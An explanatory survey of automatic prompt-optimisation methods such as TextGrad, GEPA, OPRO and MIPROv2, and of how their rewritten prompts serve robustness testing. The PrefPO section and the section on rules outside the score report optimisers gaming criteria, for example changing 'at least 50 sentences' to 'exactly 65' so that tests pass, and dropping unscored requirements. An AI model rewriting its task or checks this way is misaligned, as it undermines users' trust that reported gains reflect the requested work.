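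TextGrad's version of the chain rule is also looser than the one in calculus, which multiplies the effect of the prompt on the answer by the effect of the answer on the error. TextGrad instead includes each piece of criticism in the request for the next, so any misunderstanding is passed on.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used experiments and case studies to examine textual-gradient methods in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. The methods often improved performance, but the experiments suggest that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how they behave. A tester should therefore not assume that consecutive prompts in a TextGrad run are small steps in one direction, or that later prompts are closer to some ideal wording.

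### The GSM8K run

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer GSM8K questions and used the stronger GPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its prompt. A program marked the answers by comparing the last number in each with the correct one. They used 200 questions for optimisation, 300 for validation and 1,319 for the final test.

Each iteration used a batch of three questions, so the 12 iterations drew 36 questions in total, possibly with repeats. After each iteration, the program ran the rewritten prompt on the validation set and adopted it only if it scored better than the previous one. Otherwise, it kept the previous prompt for the next iteration.

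The seed prompt consisted of a sentence announcing a mathematical question, "Think step by step" and a required format for the final line. The finished prompt kept the format but replaced "Think step by step" with instructions to "Restate the problem in your own words", break it into smaller steps with each calculation explained, and "re-check your calculations for accuracy". It also asked for proper mathematical notation.

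Accuracy on the test set rose from 72.9% to 81.1%, or about 108 more problems solved. The standard error of the difference is under 2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Better formatting probably explains little of it, because the marking program took the last number whatever its format.

An optimiser in DSPy, a toolkit for building systems out of language-model calls, also reached 81.1% accuracy. It left the instruction unchanged and added eight worked examples. Combining TextGrad's instruction with those examples gave 82.1%, so detailed advice and worked examples seem to have given GPT-3.5-Turbo much the same help on this benchmark.

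The validation check is needed, though the metaphor might suggest otherwise, because a rewrite based on three questions can easily make the prompt worse on the others. The check stops most such changes, but its scores are noisy. With 300 questions and an accuracy near 80%, a single score has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the program will sometimes adopt a rewrite that scored well only by chance. These scores also determine which prompt the model rewrites next, so the validation set guides the search as well as the choice among finished prompts.

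A TextGrad run needs about 3,600 answers from the scorer model (12 validation passes plus 36 training answers), less than 1% of the 416,000 in a default OPRO run on the same benchmark. But the resulting collection of prompts is much smaller, with only the seed prompt and 12 rewrites, some of which were rejected.

### How GEPA keeps several lines of prompts alive

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) also rewrites prompts from criticism, but it can start from any of several earlier prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems in which several language-model calls, each with its own prompt, work on one question. Their paper was an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

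GEPA gives its optimiser model a record of the whole run. For a question that requires searching for documents, the record includes the search queries, summaries of the results, the answering model's reasoning and a note on which relevant documents are still missing. For a coding task, it can include compiler error messages. This record gives the optimiser a better chance of identifying which prompt in the system caused the failure than a right-or-wrong score would.

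One iteration has five steps:

1. The program picks an existing candidate, which is a complete set of prompts for the system.
2. It runs the candidate on three questions from the optimisation set and collects the records and feedback.
3. The optimiser model rewrites one of the prompts. The program takes the prompts in turn, so each gets revised.
4. The program runs the new candidate on the same three questions.
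5. If the score has improved, the new candidate joins the pool, and the program scores it on the whole validation set.

The choice in step 1 distinguishes GEPA from TextGrad. For each validation question, the program finds the candidates with the highest score. It then sets aside any candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. It picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which that candidate is best or tied for best.

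Suppose three prompts have these results on four questions:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| C | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 25% |

A dominates B, so the program won't choose B for rewriting. C has the lowest accuracy but solves question 4, which no other prompt solves. The next rewrite starts from A with probability three in four and from C with probability one in four. A method that always rewrites the most accurate prompt would never return to C and would lose whatever in C's wording helped with question 4.

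Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by changing only how GEPA chooses candidates. With Qwen3 8B, an open model, the average score on four benchmarks was 48.8 before optimisation. Always rewriting the best candidate, which resembles TextGrad's approach, raised it to 54.9. Keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does, gave 54.0, and GEPA's rule gave 61.3. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise formatting instructions, always rewriting the best candidate lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4.

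Agrawal and colleagues also compared the complete methods on six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, where TextGrad gained 6.1 points on average and GEPA gained 12.2. They gave both methods the same scores and feedback, but part of the gap may exist because the version of TextGrad they ran could not use separate feedback for each prompt in the system.

### How GEPA's prompts grow

Prompts published from several stages of a GEPA run on PUPA show how far a prompt can move from its seed. In PUPA, a trusted model must rewrite a user's private request to consult an outside model without revealing personal details. The seed prompt states the task in two sentences and scored 82.3. An early rewrite added numbered rules on names, dates, locations and web addresses, and scored 91.0. Two later versions scored 94.4 and 94.7, which is no real difference on 111 validation questions.

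By then the prompt was more than a page long and contained advice on particular cases, such as replacing a university course code with "an interdisciplinary health minor". The prompt grew because GEPA's meta-prompt instructs the optimiser model to include all the specialised facts it can find in the examples. Long GEPA prompts are therefore partly summaries of the training questions, which raises the questions of whether they overfit and whether they set the same task as the seed prompt.

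GEPA's final pool of candidates is small. Agrawal and colleagues' runs requested between 17 and 92 rewrites, and only those that improved results on the three questions used to test them went on to full validation. Each request uses six test runs and each accepted candidate uses a full pass over the validation set, so the published budgets for Qwen3 8B imply final pools of roughly 12 to 29 candidates, counting the seed. The system for HoVer, a benchmark of finding the documents needed to check a claim, has four prompts, and GEPA rewrites one at a time, so a pool of 22 candidates there holds only about five new wordings of each prompt.

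### EvoPrompt and MIPROv2

*EvoPrompt* (2023) searches for better prompts with evolutionary algorithms, using a language model to combine and alter them. In its genetic version, the program selects two parent prompts from a population, and the model combines parts of both into a new prompt (crossover), then alters the result. A second version uses differential evolution, in which the model finds where two prompts differ, alters those parts and combines them with a third prompt. The method consistently improved on handwritten instructions across 31 datasets. Crossover spreads successful phrases through the population, so two prompts from a late generation may share wording even when neither is a rewrite of the other.

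MIPROv2, another optimiser in DSPy, changes both the instruction and the worked examples in a prompt. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it first prepares candidate instructions and collections of examples for each prompt in the system, taking the examples from questions the model has already solved. It then tries combinations, using a statistical estimate of which instructions and examples score well to choose the next one to test. In its heaviest setting, it prepares 18 instructions and 18 collections, giving 324 possible combinations for a single prompt. Two MIPROv2 prompts with different scores may differ only in their examples, so a tester interested in wording needs to hold one collection fixed and compare the 18 instructions under it.

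### What each method leaves for a tester

The methods produce collections that differ greatly in size and shape. The numbers below come from the published settings, and those for ProTeGi and GEPA are estimates based on the settings and budgets.

| Method | What a run leaves | Size | How the prompts are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | A scored list | Up to 1,600 prompts | Each follows a reading of the best 20 so far |
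| ProTeGi | A tree with up to four branches continuing at each step | Up to about 170 tested prompts | Edits and paraphrases of the surviving prompts |
| TextGrad | One chain | A seed and 12 rewrites | Each revises the last accepted prompt |
| GEPA | A branching pool | About 12 to 29 candidates | Several lines descend from one seed |
| EvoPrompt | A population | Chosen by the user | New prompts mix parts of earlier ones |
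| MIPROv2 | A grid | 18 instructions by 18 example collections | Instructions and examples vary separately |

A single TextGrad chain is the weakest basis for measuring sensitivity, because each prompt inherits most of its content from the one before. A chain of 13 prompts therefore holds much less information than 13 independent wordings would. Running TextGrad several times from different seeds would help more than running it for longer. The rejected rewrites are also worth keeping, because the accepted prompts alone leave out many of the wordings on which the model did badly.

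GEPA's pool is more varied because its selection rule keeps prompts that succeed on different questions. GEPA also records how every accepted candidate did on every validation question. A tester can use those results to calculate PromptSensiScore, the question-by-question measure from Zhuo and colleagues, without running the model again. The other methods could provide the same data if the program saved each answer, but OPRO needs only the overall accuracy, so a user may not have kept the rest. GEPA's results for rejected candidates are incomplete because it tested each of them on only three questions.

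### How much the elaborate search adds

All of these optimisers write several prompts and keep those that score well. Some of their success may come from that alone, with criticism, evolution or statistical search contributing little. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a simple control program. The program gives a language model a few randomly chosen training examples and asks it for a prompt, scores the prompt on part of the validation set, and keeps it if it is the best so far. The program never gives the model earlier prompts, scores or criticism. On HotpotQA, it generated only 20 prompts and tested each on 50 questions.

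Chen compared this control with GEPA and MIPROv2 on the six benchmarks from the GEPA paper. These are the test scores with GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Simple control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
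| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Average | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The control matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer test runs, and it cost an average of $7.70 per benchmark, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. With Qwen3 8B, the control averaged 62.1 and GEPA averaged 62.5. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, which involve longer reasoning, and the control did better on PUPA and HoVer.

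The exact tie depends partly on which runs Chen chose to report. On HoVer, the control scored only 45.7 with a small budget, so Chen reported a much longer run that used about as many tests as GEPA. With the small-budget score, the control's average would be 59.6. A longer run on HotpotQA also raised the control's score, from 59.0 to 63.7, but Chen kept the shorter run in the main comparison. Using both longer runs would put the control's average at 61.9. These are single runs, and on a test set of 300 questions, a gap of 6 points could be partly luck. The results are much stronger evidence that simple generation and selection get most of the benefit than that either method is better.

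Starting scores also vary between papers, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. Qwen3 8B's unoptimised score on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems, is 27.3 in Agrawal and colleagues' results and 47.3 in Chen's.

StablePrompt uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts, rewarding it for prompts that score well. In a second experiment, Chen froze that model. On two groups of classification tasks, the frozen and trained versions differed by at most 0.4 points. Training helped by 1.8 points on MMLU and by 2.3 on a group of open-ended tasks. On a third group, it helped by 4.4 points at first, but the frozen version caught up when it ran for about three times as long. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison with GEPA because only the training changed, but it comes from a single small model, Gemma 1.1 7B.

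Chen's findings seem to contradict the OPRO paper, in which none of 50 instructions written in one step beat the seed prompt on GSM8K. One possible reason is that Chen's control gave the model new examples for each prompt, which encourages variety, while the OPRO comparison gave its model no new information between instructions. Another is that GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B are probably better at writing prompts than PaLM 2-L-IT was in 2023. Chen suggests that strong instruction-trained models have already learned a good deal about writing prompts, but did not test this by varying the model's strength.

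The findings also do not contradict Agrawal and colleagues' experiment on choosing candidates. A search that keeps rewriting one prompt can get stuck, and GEPA's rule lets it continue from other prompts. The simple control avoids getting stuck by starting afresh every time.

Starting afresh also suits robustness testing, because the prompts don't descend from one another and so come closer to independent samples of how one model would word the task. The selected prompts are also shorter. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, the control's optimised prompt had 591 tokens, against 2,105 for GEPA's and 2,521 for MIPROv2's. But the model infers the task from a few examples each time, so two prompts based on different examples may describe different tasks.

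## Whether the rewritten prompts still mean the same thing

Two prompts from the same optimisation run can differ in much more than wording. A score difference between them shows prompt sensitivity only if both set the same task and give the model the same help with it. Optimisers make three kinds of rewrite, and a tester needs to tell them apart:

| Kind of rewrite | What changes | Example, starting from "Count the vegetables in this list" |
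|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Only the words | "How many vegetables does this list contain?" |
| Added strategy | Advice on how to reach the answer | "Write down the quantity of each vegetable, then add up the quantities" |
| Changed task or output rule | Which responses are acceptable | "Count the vegetables and fruit in this list" |

If a response could fully satisfy the old prompt but not the new one, or the new but not the old, the rewrite has changed the task or an output rule. An added strategy doesn't change the right answer, but it gives the model information that the old prompt didn't.

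### Sorting the edits in TextGrad's counting prompt

TextGrad's object-counting prompt, which raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%, is a good one to sort because Yuksekgonul and colleagues published it in full beside its seed prompt. Both open with the same sentence about answering a reasoning question. The rest differs as follows:

| Seed prompt | Finished prompt | Kind of rewrite |
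|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | List each item with its quantity, then add up the list | Added strategy |
| Nothing | "Double-check the final count" | Added strategy |
| Nothing | Verify that each item is relevant to the question | Added strategy, though it also clarifies the task |
| Nothing | Handle possible errors or ambiguities in the input | Possibly a changed task |
| The last line must give the answer in a set format | The final answer must appear clearly in the same format | Changed output rule |

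None of these edits is a pure paraphrase. Even the last one, which looks like a paraphrase, drops the requirement that the answer be on the last line. A model could follow the finished prompt by giving its answer and then checking the count underneath. TextGrad's marking program, which takes the last number, might then take a number from the check instead of the answer. A program that reads only the last line would miss the answer.

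Most of the 14-point gain probably came from the counting method. People also make fewer mistakes when they write down each quantity before adding them up, and that improvement isn't sensitivity to wording. The experiment can't show how much the wording contributed, because it tested only one wording of the seed prompt and one of the finished prompt.

A tester could separate the effect of wording from that of strategy by running ten paraphrases of the seed prompt and ten of the finished prompt. Suppose the seed paraphrases scored between 75% and 80%, and the finished ones between 89% and 93%. Scores would then vary by 4 or 5 points with wording, and the strategy would account for most of the gap between the groups. If each group instead ranged over 15 points, the tester could learn little about either effect from the original comparison.

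How much a model depends on advice is worth measuring, since many users don't know what advice to give. One could object that a robust model should find the counting method without help, but a model can depend heavily on advice and still respond in the same way to every wording of it. Dependence on advice and sensitivity to wording therefore need separate measurements.

The same sorting helps with the three GSM8K instructions from the OPRO paper. "Let's think step by step." scored 11.3 points higher than "Let's solve the problem together.", but only the first suggests a method, so some of that gap may be due to strategy. The largest gap, 22.4 points, is between two instructions that both ask for step-by-step work, so it is better evidence of sensitivity to wording.

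### APE asks for the same meaning

APE, the predecessor that OPRO departed from, can include an explicit request for paraphrases. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. In the first, a language model receives a few inputs with their correct outputs, typically five pairs, and generates instructions that might have produced them. The program scores many candidates and keeps the best. In the optional second stage, the model receives each surviving instruction with a request to "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning."

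That second stage produces the sort of prompts that a sensitivity test needs. However, APE skips it by default because the researchers found that it improved the candidates overall but rarely produced an instruction better than the best one from the first stage. The prompts from a default APE run are therefore separate guesses about the task, and some may be wrong.

On a rhyming task, four of the five APE instructions that survived scoring told the model to repeat the input word. Accuracy was nearly perfect because the marking program counted every word as rhyming with itself. When Zhou and colleagues added worked examples with real rhymes, the examples conflicted with the instruction and accuracy fell sharply. Asking for paraphrases would not have helped, since a faithful paraphrase of "repeat the word" still sets the wrong task. Zhou and colleagues report that APE matched or beat human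 prompt writers on 24 tasks, including rhyming.

### Two meanings of semantic drift

Researchers often call a change of meaning during optimisation *semantic drift*, but they don't all use the term the same way. *Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the distance between the original and rewritten prompts, measured by turning both into vectors with an embedding model and comparing the vectors' directions. Drift counts as significant when the distance reaches a threshold that the user chooses. The paper's prompts are for image generators, where a rewrite can produce a more attractive picture of something the user didn't request.

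Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RIOT*, use the term for a loss of useful content, which makes a prompt fail on cases that it used to handle. Their optimiser, RiOT, builds on TextGrad and merges each rewrite with the prompt before it, sentence by sentence:

1. It keeps a sentence from the old prompt if some sentence in the rewrite has a similarity of at least 0.75 to it.
2. It adds a sentence from the rewrite if no sentence in the old prompt has a similarity of 0.5 or more to it.

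On GSM8K, RiOT's prompts scored 81.2% with this merging step and 68.8% without it. The test had only 100 questions, but a 12-point gap is still fairly convincing evidence that merging helps accuracy.

Merging an old prompt with its rewrite can still lose meaning. The first rule keeps an old sentence only if one in the rewrite resembles it, so it loses any requirement that the rewrite drops entirely. RiOT's published GSM8K prompt keeps the answer format but never states that the task is to solve a mathematics problem. It tells the model to treat weekdays and weekends separately, which probably comes from a training question. It also includes advice on what "the prompt" should do, apparently left over from criticism of an earlier version. A paper that reports reduced semantic drift may therefore have shown that scores improved without showing that the prompts stayed closer in meaning.

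### What kinds of text optimisers add

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) is the largest study of individual edits. It covers 19,803 pairs of consecutive prompts, with the change in accuracy for each pair. Of these, 2,095 came from DSPy's MIPROv2 optimiser and 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA. The runs used 11 benchmarks and five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1.

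Gong and Wen examined the edits in two main ways. They had GPT-4o rate each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity and irrelevant material. They also searched the inserted text for four groups of stock phrases: requests for reasoning, numbered steps, reminders such as "make sure to" and "do not", and calls for brevity or simplicity. Requests for reasoning and numbered steps are added strategies, calls for brevity are output rules, and reminders can be either.

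They then compared accuracy changes for edits with and without each feature. To make the comparison fairer, they weighted the pairs so that both groups had similar starting prompts, models and datasets. Four associations survived correction for the large number of tests, all of them from the DSPy pairs:

| Edit | Benchmarks | Accuracy change compared with other edits |
|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant material | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
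| More advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 points |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | GSM8K and MultiArith | −10.3 points |
| Calls for brevity or simplicity | Boolean expressions and coin flips | −8.3 points |

The brevity result is the most consistent, because accuracy fell on both benchmarks. The reminder result comes mainly from MultiArith, where the unweighted difference was 27.7 points. On GSM8K the difference was only 1.9 points, based on 14 edits.

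None of these associations shows that an edit caused the change. An optimiser may add reminders because a prompt is already failing, and most edits alter several things at once. MIPROv2 also chooses combinations from a grid instead of revising its last prompt, so many of these "edits" are differences between consecutive trials. Some of the same patterns appeared in simple features of the TextGrad and GEPA pairs, such as word count, but this was only a partial check.

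The study is still useful for deciding how to treat optimiser prompts because it shows that the same kind of addition can go with gains on one task and losses on another. A tester therefore can't cancel out the effect of strategies by averaging over many prompts. But Gong and Wen didn't count paraphrases or changed tasks, so their figures don't show what share of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

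### What happens to rules outside the score

Many prompts contain rules that are not scored, so an optimiser could drop one without lowering the score. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests whether this happens. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs.

They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each on three benchmarks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the optimiser model. For two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, the seed prompt included four rules:

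- Respond with a single JSON object, a structured text format, and nothing else.
- On HotpotQA, cite the paragraphs that support the answer.
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain enough information.
- Keep the answer to 20 words or fewer.

The optimisers received only the score for correct answers. Han and Kim checked the rules with ordinary code and calculated a *net regression rate*, which is the number of new violations minus the number of repaired ones, divided by the number of test questions.

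On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, and citation violations rose by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points. Han and Kim looked at the failed responses and found that the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and that a 200-token limit often cut the response off before the answer appeared. Their code counted each missing answer as a violation of every rule about its content, so by the preregistered criterion, all three optimisers had broken rules that they weren't scored on.

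They ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA result | Limit | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable JSON object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable JSON object | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression on citations | 200 | – | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
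| Net regression on citations | 1,024 | – | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

With a higher output limit, the citation problem disappeared. MIPROv2 went from the lowest accuracy of the three optimisers to the highest, so the ranking of optimisers can depend on the output limit. The model still broke the rule to write only JSON, adding reasoning before the object in 26% to 62% of responses, compared with 2.7% under the seed prompt.

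Across the two question-answering benchmarks, the rewritten prompts kept the key phrase of a rule in 61 of 63 cases. An added strategy can therefore conflict with an output rule that is still in the prompt word for word, and searching for the rule's key phrase would not reveal the conflict.

The evidence for harm is narrow. SQuAD 2.0 showed no real regression, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, started at 91% and hardly changed. With the seed prompt, over 90% of HotpotQA responses already broke the strict JSON rule, mostly by putting formatting marks around the object, so the study could not have detected much further decline. Each run tried no more than ten distinct prompts, and longer searches might alter the rules more.

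### Longer prompts and gamed criteria

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reports larger changes when the optimiser's target was the rules themselves. The researchers took 148 IFEval prompts on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts, and optimised each prompt separately. Their method, also called PrefPO, has a language model compare the outputs of two prompts, then rewrites the prompt that lost. A variant called PrefPO-Minimal also tells the optimiser model to change as little as possible.

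| Method | Length compared with the original | Word overlap with the original, from 0 to 1 | Prompts flagged for gaming | Passed all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 0.13 | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 0.20 | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 times | 0.42 | 31% | 75.7% |

Asking for minimal changes kept the prompts much closer to the originals. It may have lowered accuracy somewhat, though the margins of error overlap. Length alone doesn't show that a prompt's meaning has changed, because repetition makes a prompt longer without necessarily adding a requirement. On BIG-Bench Hard, up to 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetition.

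Gaming changes the task. In one example, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences to one for exactly 65. The new target leaves room for miscounting, so the model passes the test more often, but a 52-sentence response satisfies the original prompt and violates the new one. Other rewrites lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original allowed.

The gaming rates come from a single judge model, GPT-4.1, which also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, presumably in error because no optimiser had changed them. If the judge had the same false-alarm rate on the rewrites and missed no real cases, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. Long prompts may cause more false alarms, which would make the difference between the two optimisers smaller. The researchers work at Distyl AI, which developed PrefPO, so an independent check would be useful.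 Still, the gap is large, and the example of the 65 sentences is clear without a judge model.

These optimisers worked on one request at a time and aimed at explicit, countable rules, which makes the rules easy to game. An optimiser that improves a general instruction for thousands of mathematics problems has fewer such shortcuts, so 86% is a poor estimate for TextGrad's prompts on GSM8K.

### Filtering by distance

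A tester who wants only paraphrases has to filter the trajectory. The cheapest filter is a limit on distance in meaning. If e(p) is the vector that an embedding model gives for prompt p, the distance from the seed prompt p to a candidate q is

```
d(p, q) = 1 − [e(p) · e(q)] / [|e(p)| × |e(q)|]

keep q if d(p, q) ≤ δ
```

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point in the same direction. The prompts that pass make up the seed prompt's *semantic neighbourhood*. An optimiser called TARE searches this neighbourhood for wordings that lower the score.

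The tester first chooses an embedding model, then sets δ using pairs of prompts that people have already marked as equivalent or different. No single value works for every embedding model, because each has its own scale. In RiOT, for example, keeping the same similarity thresholds but switching to an older embedding model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 81.2% to 60.2%, which was also the accuracy of the unoptimised prompt.

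A robustness test should also measure each candidate's distance from the seed prompt rather than from the prompt it revises, because twenty small edits can each stay within the limit but together produce a prompt about something else.

A word-level limit does much the same job without an embedding model. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, use one in a system that tidies users' prompts before a small model answers them. Their distance is 1 minus a weighted similarity:

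```
similarity = 0.5 × matching characters, in order
           + 0.3 × shared short sequences
           + 0.2 × shared words

D = 1 − similarity
```

The middle term combines three-character sequences and pairs of neighbouring words. The last term gives common words such as "the" a fifth of the normal weight. POaaS normally accepts a paraphrase if D is at most 0.08. It adds a penalty if the paraphrase omits too many of the original's numbers, names, quotations or web addresses.

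A small edit can pass this filter and reverse a rule. Take these two prompts:

- "Count the vegetables in this list and reply with the total only. Do not count fruit."
- "Count the vegetables in this list and reply with the total only. Do count fruit."

The three similarities are 0.976, 0.877 and 0.974, giving an overall similarity of 0.946 and a distance of 0.054. The edit passes easily, even though it changes the correct total for any list that contains fruit. Checking that numbers and names are preserved doesn't catch the change, because the prompt has none. "How many vegetables does this list contain? Leave out any fruit and give just the total." keeps the original task but fails by a wide margin, because it shares few word sequences with the original prompt.

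Besides measuring distance, Shim and colleagues use a second model to check each paraphrase for changed meanings and dropped constraints, and this check might well catch the missing "not". A strict word-level limit has a further drawback for a robustness test, because it removes the most differently worded paraphrases, which may be the ones most likely to expose a weakness.

### Checking entailment and task rules

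An entailment check addresses the missing "not" more directly. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Since prompts are commands, the tester first turns each requirement into a statement about the response, such as "The response has at least 50 sentences." An entailment model or a general language model then judges both directions:

| New entails old | Old entails new | Likely kind of rewrite |
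|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Paraphrase |
| Yes | No | Added strategy or stricter rule |
| No | Yes | Dropped requirement |
| No | No | Changed task, or several changes together |

Entailment needs to be checked in both directions. TextGrad's edit changed "at least 50 sentences" to "exactly 65 sentences". Any response that follows the new rule also follows the old one, so a check in that direction alone would accept the edit. The reverse check rejects it because a response can have at least 50 sentences without having exactly 65.

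The entailment check works best on one requirement at a time. TextGrad's complete counting prompt fails it in both directions. The original prompt doesn't entail the rewrite, because the rewrite adds a method, and the rewrite doesn't entail the original, because it no longer requires the answer on the last line. A tester couldn't learn from that result alone that most of the edits are added strategies. Entailment also can't distinguish an added strategy from a stricter rule, so a checklist is useful.

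The tester writes a checklist before the optimisation run, listing every rule an acceptable response must follow: what to count, which answers are allowed, what format to use and when to decline. A reader or a model compares each candidate prompt with the list, looking for rules that are missing, new, stricter or in conflict with other text. Then the tester runs the prompts and checks the responses with code, as Han and Kim did. Their results suggest setting a generous output limit and counting unreadable responses separately from broken rules.

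The pass mark also needs some tolerance. Han and Kim tried rejecting any prompt with a net increase in violations of any rule on the validation questions. On HotpotQA, this rejected all 21 optimised candidates. In three runs, it also rejected the seed prompt on a second evaluation because one or two responses had changed by chance. Including the rules in the optimisation score worked better for GEPA, where strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74% of responses and accuracy fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, valid JSON rose from 64% to 78%, but accuracy fell by 14 points.

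### Human review

People should read the prompts that pass the automatic filters, or at least a random sample of them. Two reviewers can separately label each prompt as a paraphrase, an added strategy or a changed task. Hiding the scores from them avoids the risk that a prompt will look like a worse match for the seed prompt because it scored badly.

The tester should ask reviewers a narrow question, such as "Would any correct response to this prompt be wrong under the other one?", so that their answers depend less on taste. When Singhal et al. asked 16 colleagues to rate prompts for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance, agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Even with a narrow question, the tester should measure agreement and have a third person settle disputes.

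Reviewers can still use some prompts that add a strategy. If eight prompts all tell the model to list the items and then add them up, and all keep the same task rules, they are paraphrases of each other, though not of the seed prompt. The spread in their results measures the model's sensitivity to wording.

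## Whether optimiser prompts are a fair sample

An optimiser's prompts can give a misleading picture of robustness even if they keep the original meaning. In use, the important measure is a model's average performance over the prompts that people write. An optimiser produces a different mix, weighted towards wordings that scored well.

### Two averages

Let a(p) be a model's accuracy with prompt p. Let u(p) be the share of users who would write p, and q(p) the share of the optimiser's collection that p makes up. The two averages are:

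```
user average      = Σ u(p) × a(p)
optimiser average = Σ q(p) × a(p)
```

Suppose a task has three wordings, with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 80%. If 30% of users write the first, 50% the second and 20% the third, the average accuracy for users is 66%. An optimiser's collection might contain the same wordings in shares of 5%, 35% and 60%, which gives an average of 75%. The accuracy on each wording hasn't changed, but the optimiser's average is higher than what users will get because it weights the wordings differently.

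The gap has two sources. The optimiser model has its own habits of phrasing, and the search then favours candidates with high scores. Let g(p) be the mix that the optimiser model would write without any selection, and let w(p) be the extra weight that selection gives to p, so that q(p) is proportional to g(p) × w(p). Then:

```
optimiser average − user average
    = (average under g − user average)     difference in writing
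    + cov(w, a) / mean(w)                  selection
```

The covariance and the mean are both over g. The writing term can have either sign. The selection term is positive if prompts that score well in the search are also more accurate in general. It is close to zero if all the candidates are about equally accurate, or if the search uses so few questions that it mostly rewards luck. (Real runs are messier, because OPRO shows the winners to the optimiser model, so selection also changes what it writes next.)

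Testers rarely know u(p), but they can try several plausible versions of it. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) does something similar for benchmark items, checking how much comparisons between models depend on the assumed distribution. Better statistics can't replace this step. PromptEval, from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), estimates how a model's performance varies over 100 or more prompt templates from a limited number of test runs. But it takes the pool of templates as given, so a pool unlike real use will produce an unrepresentative estimate.

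### Selection makes the spread look small

OPRO's later batches vary less in accuracy because they build on instructions that already score well. The scorer model has the same weights at step 200 as at step 1, so it can't have become less sensitive to wording. A tester who measured the spread in accuracy over only the last few batches could mistake a sensitive model for a robust one.

Yang and colleagues weren't testing robustness, so that is an inference, but their published GSM8K scores allow a rough check. The table compares the best instruction from each of four optimiser models with the paper's non-empty baseline instructions. For PaLM 2-L, the comparison group also includes the two "together" sentences that Yang and colleagues used to illustrate sensitivity.

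| Scorer model | Instructions | Mean accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | Four from OPRO | 78.3% | 5.7 points |
| PaLM 2-L | Five others | 60.3% | 22.4 points |
| text-bison | Four from OPRO | 65.5% | 5.8 points |
| text-bison | Three others | 63.0% | 6.5 points |

PaLM 2-L looks 18 points more accurate and about a quarter as sensitive when tested only on OPRO's instructions. The comparison group still has a spread of 13 points without the two "together" sentences. Selection made little difference to either measure on text-bison, which was instruction-tuned. The sets are tiny, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the PaLM 2-L results show that a selected set can badly misrepresent a model's accuracy and sensitivity.

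Scoring the prompts again on new questions removes only part of the problem. Some of any winner's score is luck, as *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) found in eight rounds of tuning a mental-health chatbot's prompt. Each round tested new versions on real users and adopted the one with the largest gain in next-day return visits, if any beat the current prompt. The measured gains compounded to 29.4%, but correcting for this luck cut that to 13.2%. New questions correct this kind of inflation, but they don't bring back the poor wordings that the search discarded, so the spread of scores stays too small.

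### Related prompts count for less

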